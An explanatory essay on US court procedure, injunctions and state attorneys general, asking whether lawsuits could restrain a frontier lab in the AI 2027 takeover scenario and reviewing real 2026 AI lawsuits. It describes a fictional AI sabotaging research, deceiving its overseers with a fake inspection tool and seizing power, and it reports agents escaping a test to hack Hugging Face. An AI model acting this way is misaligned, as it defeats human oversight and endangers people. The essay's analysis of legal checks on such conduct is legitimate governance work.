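# Courts, injunctions and state attorneys general in AI takeover scenarios

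## What a court can order and who can ask for it

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge in the United States can use one to make a company stop what it is doing, and in an emergency can do so before trial. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A takeover scenario is a narrative with dated events in which AI systems, or a few people commanding them, gain control that others cannot reverse. The decisive events usually take weeks or months, and company leaders, a president and a few officials make the choices. Whether a lawsuit could change what a lab does in that time depends on who can sue, what they must prove, how soon a judge acts, what the order can command and whether the lab obeys it.

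### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint. In it, according to the federal judiciary's introduction *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction (the legal power to decide the matter) and asks for relief. Federal courts can hear only some disputes. The judiciary's guide for journalists lists questions about the Constitution or federal law, disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000, and cases in which the federal government is a party. Other claims go to state courts, which have their own rules of procedure. A claim that a lab has broken a state's charity law will often belong there.

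The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. It can instead ask the judge to dismiss the case, for example because the law recognises no such claim or because the plaintiff lacks standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, so merely thinking that a lab is reckless is not enough.

If the case survives, the judge sets a timetable for discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Outsiders could learn a lot at this stage about what a lab knows about its own models, although journalists have no right to attend the questioning. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial when no factual dispute requires one. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the loser can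 appeal. Most cases end before trial because the parties settle or the judge decides the case from written filings.

A lawsuit moves slowly, and the defendant can take three weeks just to answer the complaint. A plaintiff who needs a court order sooner files an emergency motion with the complaint. The judge then rules on limited evidence, mostly sworn written statements, long before discovery has produced the lab's internal documents.

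A judge who learns that a lab has lost control of a model can do nothing about it until somebody with a legal claim files a case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) shows how seriously the justices take this limit. A jury had convicted an immigration consultant of encouraging people to stay in the country unlawfully. On her appeal, the judges invited three outside organisations to argue a free-speech point that her lawyers had never raised, and then struck down the statute on that point. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, quoting an earlier opinion, wrote that courts "wait for cases to come to [them]", though she allowed that the principle is flexible. Once a case is open, a judge can also issue some orders without a request, according to *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a briefing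 by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

### Orders before and after trial

The fastest order is the temporary restraining order, or TRO, an emergency injunction that lasts days or weeks. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs TROs. A judge can grant a TRO without notice to the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the judge should not require notice.

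A TRO granted without notice expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for good cause by up to another 14 days, but any longer extension needs the defendant's consent. (The journalists' guide gives the 14-day limit but omits the extension.) The defendant can ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees. The hearing on a longer order takes precedence over almost everything else on the judge's calendar, and if the plaintiff does not go ahead with it, the judge must dissolve the TRO.

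That longer order is the preliminary injunction. A judge can grant it only after notice to the defendant, normally after a hearing, and it lasts until the court decides the case. Rule 65 lets the judge bring the trial forward and combine it with the hearing, so that one proceeding settles both the emergency request and the underlying claim. A plaintiff who wins on the underlying claim can get a permanent injunction, which lasts indefinitely unless the judge sets an end date or a court later changes or overturns it.

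Each of these orders must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do or stop doing. An order to run no further training on a named cluster might meet that standard, but an order to "make the model safe" would not. The order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else in active concert with them, provided that they have actual notice of it. A cloud provider that knowingly helped a lab to continue a forbidden run could therefore be held in contempt, but the order would not apply to a rival lab doing a similar run of its own. Because these orders bind only people and organisations, if a model is already acting against its operators' wishes, a judge can command only those who might still be able to switch it off.

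Before a TRO or a preliminary injunction takes effect, the plaintiff normally has to post a bond, also called security, to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. The judge sets the amount. Judges often require nothing, or a token sum, when they find that a mistaken order would not hurt the defendant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025). A judge would have trouble finding that about a halted training run. If idle chips cost the lab $5 million a day, for example, a 28-day halt would cost $140 million, and a judge who took that figure at face value could set a bond that no group of former employees could pay. The federal government is exempt from posting a bond, but Rule 65 contains no such exemption for states.

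A lab that loses will usually appeal at once, since a party can generally appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the trial. It will also ask for a stay, an order that temporarily suspends a ruling or a proceeding. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished a stay from an injunction, which directs a person's conduct. To get a stay, the applicant must make a strong showing that it will probably win the appeal and must show that it will suffer irreparable injury without one. The judges also consider harm to the other parties and the public interest. If an appeals court stays an injunction against a training run, the lab can resume training and may finish the run before the appeal is decided.

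Courts enforce injunctions by holding violators in contempt. Civil contempt pressures a party to comply or compensates those harmed by its disobedience, while criminal contempt punishes. Either can bring fines or jail. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. The U.S. Marshals Service, which is part of the Justice Department, carries out the penalties that federal judges impose. If a party fails to perform a specific act required by a judgment, Rule 70 also lets the court appoint someone else to do it at the party's expense. In principle, the court could appoint an outside engineer to shut down a cluster, but the engineer would still need access and know-how.

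### The *Winter* test and a request to halt a training run

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order is in the public interest. Environmental groups had sued the Navy over sonar exercises off southern California, which they said injured whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts imposed restrictions, including a requirement that ships shut down their sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged.

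Suppose several former employees ask a federal judge to halt a frontier lab's training run. They swear that the model already evades its monitors and that the run will make it far more capable.

To show likely success, the former employees need a legal claim, and danger alone is not one. They have to identify a statute, a contract or some other duty that the lab has probably broken, and the duty has to fit the order they want. A poor fit hurt the plaintiffs in *Winter*. Their underlying complaint was that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement, and the justices saw no basis in that for stopping the sonar while the Navy wrote one. If the former employees rely on a law that requires a lab to publish a safety plan, the lab can argue that the court should order it to publish the plan and let the run continue.

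Irreparable harm means harm that money paid later could not make good. Mass death qualifies, so the parties would argue over whether it was "likely". The appeals court in *Winter* had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm where the legal case was strong. The U.S. Supreme Court called that too lenient, citing a treatise that says judges do not grant these orders to prevent "the possibility of some remote future injury". A five per cent chance of catastrophe is not likely in the ordinary sense, however many people it would kill. Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale that would let a very strong legal claim make up for less certain harm. One remark in the majority opinion does help the former employees. The justices thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects".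 A lab training at a scale that nobody has tried before would have no such record.

On the balance of hardships, the lab would point to idle chips, disrupted schedules and ground lost to competitors. The former employees might answer that those losses are guesswork, but that argument failed in *Winter*. The appeals court had called the Navy's predicted losses "speculative", and the Supreme Court replied that this is almost always so when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. It accepted senior officers' predictions about how the restrictions would affect training. This treats the two sides unevenly, since the plaintiff had to show that its predicted harm was likely, while the Court deferred to the defendant's predictions. But the Court was deferring to military judgment, and a private company cannot claim that deference for itself. A lab is in a better position if its Pentagon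 customers are willing to sign declarations.

Both sides would claim the public interest. The lab would cite foreign rivals and national defence, and *Winter* is a bad precedent for anyone arguing against that. The majority was willing to assume that irreparable injury was likely, but it still ruled for the Navy and did not find the question close. It also wrote that military interests do not always prevail. The harm weighed against them in that case was to animals that the plaintiffs watched and studied. If the former employees had credible evidence of a threat to human lives, it would weigh more.

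The sonar orders suggest that plaintiffs may do better by asking for less. The trial judge first banned the sonar outright during the exercises, and the appeals court found that too broad. The judge's replacement order allowed the exercises under six conditions. The Navy challenged only two of them, and the other four, including a 12-mile exclusion zone along the coast, stayed in force. An order that the lab preserve its logs, or keep the new model off its internal network until a hearing, would burden the lab far less than a halt and be easier to defend on appeal, though it might not be enough to matter in a takeover scenario.

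### State attorneys general

Former employees are weak plaintiffs because they may lack standing, money for a bond and access to the lab's current documents. A state attorney general has fewer of these problems. As the state's chief legal officer, the attorney general can investigate and sue for the public and supervises charities. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists typical duties that include consumer protection, antitrust, civil suits on behalf of the state and representing the public's interest in charitable trusts. The charity work matters for AI because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. All attorneys general bring civil enforcement actions, according to the association, but only those of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can also prosecute any violation of state criminal law.

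An attorney general who enforces a state statute in state court generally sues in the name of the public and, unlike a private plaintiff, does not need to have been personally injured. The office can also use older claims such as fraud and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares), which the National Association of Attorneys General describes as tools for emerging issues. It still has to ask a judge for an injunction, and the judge must find a legal basis for one.

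The federal Justice Department enforces federal law under an attorney general whom the president appoints and can dismiss. State attorneys general do not answer to the president. Voters elect them in 43 states, according to Wikipedia's *State attorney general*, and in the rest a governor, a legislature or, in Tennessee, the state supreme court chooses them. They often sue the federal government. The attorney general of Texas did so 48 times between 2010 and 2016, according to Constituting America's *The Role of the State Attorney General*. If the White House backed the lab, a state attorney general could therefore still go to court when the Justice Department would not. But if the case ended in a federal contempt order, the Marshals, who work for the Justice Department, would be responsible for enforcing it.

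## Where courts appear in takeover scenarios, and how much time the stories allow

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional American lab, automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. No judge rules on anything, and no state attorney general appears. In February 2027 OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A footnote gives the reasons Congress and the courts could not: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop". The rest of the story has enough dates and numbers to check most of these claims.

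### The plot

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. The copies make about a year of algorithmic progress each week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Tests by an older model and probes of Agent-4's internal activity turn up signs of sabotage. OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate an internal memo, and the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

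In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House expands an existing Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The story splits into two endings at the committee's 6–4 vote.

In the race ending, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, and by December cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly. In mid-2030 its successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to slow down. Researchers then catch Agent-4 lying about its work, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds safer models. Humans survive, but a committee of executives and officials controls the superintelligence.

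### The legal passages

| Month | Legal step or threat | What follows in the story |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | The Pentagon contract requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers | Nobody sues |
| July 2027 | Rival labs push for regulation to slow OpenBrain | They are too late, because OpenBrain has the president's support |
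| August 2027 | The White House plans for a possible seizure of rivals' data centres | The writers warn of "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resist |
| October 2027 | Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and alignment researchers | No testimony or documents appear |
| November 2027 (slowdown ending) | The president shuts down five rival projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain | The plan works because the rivals' leaders do not sue and accept token payments |
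| March 2028 (slowdown ending) | The committee debates how much its AI may help election candidates | Both major parties get equal access, partly because members expect Congress, the public and the courts to object to anything else |

The August warning is hard to reconcile with the February footnote. If judges deferred to the president, a lawsuit by the rival labs would fail quickly and nobody would call it a nightmare. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the government might have to buy the executives off, so they must think a court could seriously obstruct a president who takes a company's property. They could still believe that courts would do nothing about OpenBrain. A company that loses its data centres has an obvious injury and plenty of money for lawyers, while a citizen who fears a rogue AI may have neither. In that case the obstacle would be a shortage of good plaintiffs rather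 than deference to the president.

In March 2028, the committee members adjust their decision to what courts might do, although nobody has filed a case. Their other motives include idealism and the threat that one of them will go public. This is the only point in the narrative where the prospect of a court objecting affects how people use the AI.

Courts do not appear in the appendices either. In the one on power grabs, the writers explain how a president or chief executive might take control of a country by making AI systems secretly loyal to himself. A chief executive could order the current models to train obedient successors, and the writers think that this "would probably not even be illegal". If they are right, a plaintiff might have no legal claim. Their proposed safeguards include training AI systems to follow the law. In an ambiguous constitutional crisis, the systems would either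 act on their own best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave it to the human military. A court would normally settle what the law required, but the writers do not mention that option.

Another appendix covers committee members who try to keep power permanently. A dissenting member can alert the press or Congress. Congress has influence only if the committee is split, because otherwise the committee has every AI system in government, industry and the military on its side. A court order would depend on the same split, because someone with physical control of the machines would have to be willing to obey it.

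The text draws on one real lawsuit, Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman. It cites emails between OpenAI's founders, which became public through court documents in the case, as evidence that people in AI companies have long worried about an AI-enabled dictatorship.

### The calendar in days

*AI 2027* dates events by month but not by day, so the time between them can only be given as a range. It calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The following figures assume that this chance ended on 31 December and that each earlier event could have fallen on any day of its month.

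| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memo (September) | End of December | 92 to 121 |
| Leak to the press (October) | Committee vote (October) | 0 to 30 |
| Leak to the press (October) | Agent-5 deployed inside OpenBrain (November) | 1 to 60 |
| Leak to the press (October) | End of December | 61 to 91 |

Only insiders could act in the month between the memo and the leak. Everyone else has two to three months after the leak, which is longer than the usual 28-day limit on a temporary restraining order but far too short for ordinary litigation. A full-scale training run of Agent-4 takes about three weeks, so OpenBrain could train a new model by the time its lawyers had to answer the complaint.

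The November date may matter more than the December one, because once Agent-5 is running, it controls what its overseers learn. It keeps alarming evidence from appearing and builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems, which gives correct answers in every test but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. A judge who asked OpenBrain for evidence in late November would probably receive a persuasive but false account. An order to switch the system off might still work then, since AI 2027 says that humans could probably have pulled the plug in December if they had tried, but the judge would have difficulty finding a reason to issue one.

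These figures depend on the forecast's pace, and the writers think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than they describe. If the political events sped up or slowed down by the same factor, the 61 to 91 days after the leak would become 12 to 18 days at one extreme and 305 to 455 days (10 to 15 months) at the other. The crisis would be over before the defendant's answer was due in the fastest case, but a court would have time for a proper hearing and an appeal in the slowest.

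Slower timelines deserve some weight. In a note to the online edition, the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario, says that its members' median date for artificial general intelligence was somewhat later than the one in the story. The group expects a later start to go with a longer crisis, though it doesn't guarantee one. If AI takes longer to match the best human programmers, that suggests the later steps are harder as well.

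The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast, and has a much longer timetable. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Ten years is enough time for trials, appeals and several elections, and for companies that dislike the restrictions to challenge them in court.

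### Secrecy

People can't sue over a danger they don't know about, and OpenBrain tells very few people what it has. In January 2027, only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 federal officials have full knowledge of Agent-2, not counting spies. The officials include 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. None are from the Justice Department. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects this kind of secrecy to let a small group make pivotal decisions with little oversight.

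This is a convincing description of February 2027, but it stops being true in October, when the *New York Times* reports that Agent-4 may be out of control and cites evaluations of its ability to help make biological weapons. The article would not prove the claim, but a plaintiff could file it with the complaint, along with a sworn statement from the whistleblower or one of the employees OpenBrain fired in May.

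Some of the danger is known outside the company even earlier. In July, a week before releasing a cheaper model called Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test it. One of them trains the model further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, reasoning that users cannot get round the safeguards while it runs on the company's servers. OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco, so the attorney general of California would have a natural interest. An investigation that began in July would have 153 to 183 days before the end of December, about twice as long as one that began with the leak. But the attorney general would need to hear about the test, and the scenario does not say whether the evaluator tells anyone outside the federal government.

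### Speed

A lawsuit over Agent-4 would also have to deal with a system that keeps changing, because from Agent-2 onwards OpenBrain updates its models every day and never really finishes training them. An injunction has to be specific, so an order in October that named Agent-4 might not cover Agent-5 in November, and OpenBrain's lawyers would certainly argue that it did not. A judge could avoid this problem by naming the hardware instead. OpenBrain could not move or replace its huge data centres within the window, so an order to keep a particular site switched off would still mean the same thing two months later.

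Speed also affects the evidence. Even in April, human researchers need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. By October, expert witnesses would be describing a system that had changed a lot since they last examined it. OpenBrain could truthfully say that the memo was out of date, and the plaintiff could reply that the system was changing too fast for anyone to check. The judge would have to decide which side should bear the uncertainty, and under *Winter* it is mostly the plaintiff.

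### Government backing

OpenBrain has a Pentagon contract from late 2026, and from October government representatives sit on the committee that runs it. It could easily find senior officers to swear that a halt would help China. Such declarations carried great weight in *Winter*, and here the officers would be describing what they see as an arms race. I think this is the best of the writers' reasons.

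The administration in the story is divided, though, and a judge who ruled against OpenBrain would have allies in Washington. Before the leak, officials are already nervous about the pace of progress and how powerful OpenBrain has become, and in October the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, want to stop AI altogether.

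A state case would be harder for the White House to control. The scenario mentions states only once, in the February footnote, which lists pre-empting state legislation among the favours the White House could do for OpenBrain. Federal pre-emption would remove some of the laws a state attorney general might enforce. Older claims such as fraud or public nuisance might survive, depending on how Congress or the administration worded the pre-emption.

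### Cooperative executives

In the slowdown ending, the leaders of the five rival labs give up their companies' computing power in return for nominal payments and positions in the merged project. Those positions give the leaders, who are best placed to sue, a reason to stay silent. Their shareholders get no positions, and would have an obvious grievance against the directors for handing over the companies' data centres for so little.

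In the race ending, nobody buys the rivals off. The trailing labs are already asking for regulation to slow OpenBrain down in July, and in August American companies other than OpenBrain hold about half of the world's AI computing power. They could afford good lawyers and a very large bond. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why these companies do not go to court after the leak. The companies might lack a suitable legal claim, or fear that a ruling against OpenBrain would later apply to them. A judge might also suspect that they wanted time to catch up, which an order against OpenBrain alone would give them.

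### Two votes on the committee

The omission matters most in October, because the committee's decision is so close. Its ten votes split 6–4 in both endings, so if two members of the race majority changed sides, the result would be the slowdown. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. A lawsuit could add to both even without producing an injunction, for example by putting a frightened researcher's sworn statement on the public record a few days before the vote. It could also backfire if members united against outside interference, or if OpenBrain's lawyers told worried employees to stop writing things down.

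The slowdown ending also suggests what a limited order might achieve. The committee at first leaves Agent-4 running. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer coordinate easily, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers isolate saved versions of the model from previous weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries so that it can control its successor. They finish in time for OpenBrain to train a replacement model before the end of October.

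A judge could order parts of this investigation, such as preserving the saved versions and letting independent experts question them, which would disrupt OpenBrain much less than a complete halt. But the investigation in the story has the company's full cooperation, and AI 2027 says this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. OpenBrain might cooperate with a court order as little as it could. Agent-4 also runs much of the company's cybersecurity by then, so the judge would be relying on people who themselves relied on Agent-4 to keep the evidence intact.

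## Finding a private plaintiff and a legal claim

Members of the public have no general right to sue because a model is dangerous. A private plaintiff needs a recognised claim, such as negligence or copyright infringement, and must show the kind of injury that claim requires. The claim also limits what the plaintiff can win, which is money for most people who might sue a frontier lab.

| Plaintiff | Claim | Injury needed | Usual remedy |
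|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to a lab's nonprofit | Breach of charitable trust | Misuse of a gift made for a stated purpose | An order to use the assets for that purpose |
| Shareholder | Breach of fiduciary duty, the directors' duty of care and loyalty | Harm to the company or to shareholders' rights | Money, or an order blocking a transaction |
| Competitor | Theft of trade secrets | Loss of valuable confidential information | Money, or an order not to use the secret |
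| Employee | Retaliation or breach of contract | Loss of a job or pay | Money or reinstatement |
| Copyright owner | Copyright infringement | Unauthorised copying | Money, sometimes an order to stop copying |
| Injured user | Negligence or product liability | Physical injury or death | Money |
| Company whose systems an AI agent entered | Computer-intrusion law | Damage or loss from the intrusion | Money and an order to stay out |
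| Person whom a public nuisance harms | Public nuisance | Harm of a different kind from the general public's | An order to end the nuisance |

### Insiders and rivals

Donors are in a weak position because the law generally leaves the supervision of charities to state attorneys general. A donor who attached conditions to a gift has a better chance. Elon Musk relied on his early donations when he sued OpenAI.

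Shareholders have a more promising route. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and Delaware law requires their directors to balance profit against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Those people can't sue to enforce this duty, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares. Once the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's planned listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion. Two per cent of that is $28 billion, so the $2 million threshold would let far more shareholders sue. They would still struggle to win, because the law protects directors' informed and disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgement would have made them.

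Competitors can afford to sue, but they need evidence from inside another company. xAI, Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former xAI employees. In June 2026 a federal judge permanently dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A stronger case might cover a model built with stolen secrets. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) notes that a company can be liable even if the system it builds from a stolen secret looks very different.

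Employees know the most about the danger, but the legal claims they can bring mainly concern their jobs. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks. An employee who won a retaliation case might recover lost pay or get the job back, but neither remedy would stop the training run.

### Copyright owners and injured users

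Copyright owners have already been injured, and they can ask a court to forbid further copying. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In March 2025, a federal judge refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train its Claude models. The judge wrote, in a passage that Sookman (2025) quotes, that the publishers had not shown that the training reduced the value of their songs or cost them a licensing deal. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in another case, but the judge there had found it liable for piracy, not for training. A lab with enough money can treat such a settlement as a development cost.

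Negligence requires a duty of care, and a lab doesn't necessarily owe one to everybody. In 2024, a judge dismissed a negligence claim that a group of authors had brought against OpenAI, because they had not alleged any legal duty to safeguard their books, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024). A user who suffers a physical injury has a stronger case. Such a user may also have a product liability claim, since a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But courts can disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a product, and a plaintiff usually can't sue until the injury has happened.

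### Harm that has not happened yet

Someone who fears a takeover has to persuade a federal court that a future injury is enough for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to monitor foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Their injury depended on a chain of uncertain events, such as the government choosing to target their contacts and a special court approving the surveillance. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

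A takeover claim would probably depend on an even longer chain of events, and the lab's lawyers could dispute every step. The lab would have to finish a dangerous model, its safeguards would have to fail, and the model would have to gain power outside the lab and then hurt the plaintiff.

*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) is more helpful to plaintiffs. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise politicians in ways that might break an Ohio law against false campaign statements. A congressman had filed a complaint against the group over similar criticism, and a state panel had found probable cause. The justices unanimously let the group challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution, and said a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough.

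Plaintiffs could try to prove a substantial risk with the labs' own estimates. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. But in *Driehaus*, the state had already used its law against the group that sued, and the decision doesn't set a percentage that counts as substantial. A judge might also ask how much of Amodei's 25 per cent comes from the defendant's next model.

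### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

*Clapper* and *Driehaus* interpret the federal Constitution's limits on federal courts, but state courts can set their own rules. That may explain why two sets of plaintiffs with claims close to a takeover scenario sued in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. This law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against a business practice that breaks another law, if they lost money or property because of the practice.

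In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court was much stricter about federal standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), saying that an organisation cannot spend its way into standing. A California court might therefore hear a case from an AI safety group that a federal court would dismiss.

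The earlier suit followed an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, since state and federal computer-crime laws allow the owner of a hacked system to seek damages and an injunction. But its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A victim can accept compensation that does nothing to reduce the risk to others.

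Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' hack of Hugging Face. The agents had not hacked LASST, but the group says the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST wants an order that bars OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission and requires the company to change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

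LASST relies on a California law against "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. OpenAI could answer that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST may still have to prove knowledge. That second law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which gives OpenAI another reason to argue that diverted staff time is not enough.

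On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business and requested a freeze on the development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create more capable ones, and building artificial general intelligence. By the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

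The nonprofits argue that these practices create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In California, a private plaintiff who sues directly for public nuisance must have suffered a special injury. The nonprofits appear to be using the Unfair Competition Law to avoid that requirement. Hayes reports in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* that they say they have had to move money and staff away from other projects.

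LASST's case is easier to turn into an order, because a ban on entering other people's computers matches the law that OpenAI allegedly broke. That ban would not stop a lab from training a more dangerous model. The freeze would, but a judge would first have to accept that developing the technology is itself unlawful. The nonprofits have useful evidence of irreparable harm. Their complaint cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which makes it harder to argue that money could repair the damage later.

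### The turbines behind a data centre

Plaintiffs who can't challenge a model in court may be able to challenge its electricity supply. Several federal environmental laws allow citizen suits, in which private groups sue a polluter to enforce the law. The groups can ask the court to order the polluter to comply, but any fines go to the U.S. Treasury (Phillis, 2026, *Waiting 26 years 'for this shoe to drop'*).

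xAI, which SpaceX now owns, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says that the turbines need permits under the Clean Air Act. That law generally requires 60 days' notice before a citizen suit. The complaint by the NAACP (2026) gives 13 February as the date of notice, and the organisation sued on the first day it could.

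| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | The NAACP gives notice | 0 |
| 14 April | It sues | 60 |
| 6 May | It requests a preliminary injunction | 82 |
| 15 June | The Justice Department asks the judge to dismiss the case | 122 |
| 19 October | The judge refuses the Justice Department's request | 248 |
| 30 October | The judge refuses xAI's own request to dismiss | 259 |
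| 30 November | The federal government seeks permission to appeal | 290 |

In *AI 2027*, the notice period alone would use up most of the 61 to 91 days between the leak and the end of December. The NAACP's lawyers said on 30 October that the judge had yet to rule on the injunction request, which had by then been pending for 177 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

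The NAACP has won the important rulings so far. Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's arguments that its trailer-mounted turbines were "mobile" and exempt, that the NAACP lacked standing, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. The NAACP's members live near the plant and breathe the air, so their injury is much more ordinary than that of people who fear a rogue AI. The Justice Department argued that Colossus 2 supports military operations. Brown said she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. But she was deciding whether the government could end the case, and national security could matter more when she weighs the public interest under *Winter*.

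xAI has kept adding turbines. The NAACP counted 27 when it gave notice. There were 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, and 69 in October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The company says it will replace the temporary turbines with a permanent plant and remove them by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. For one continuing violation, that is about $45 million a year. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so only an order to switch off the turbines would be likely to change its plans. Even then, xAI could restart them once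 it had permits, regardless of what AI it was training.

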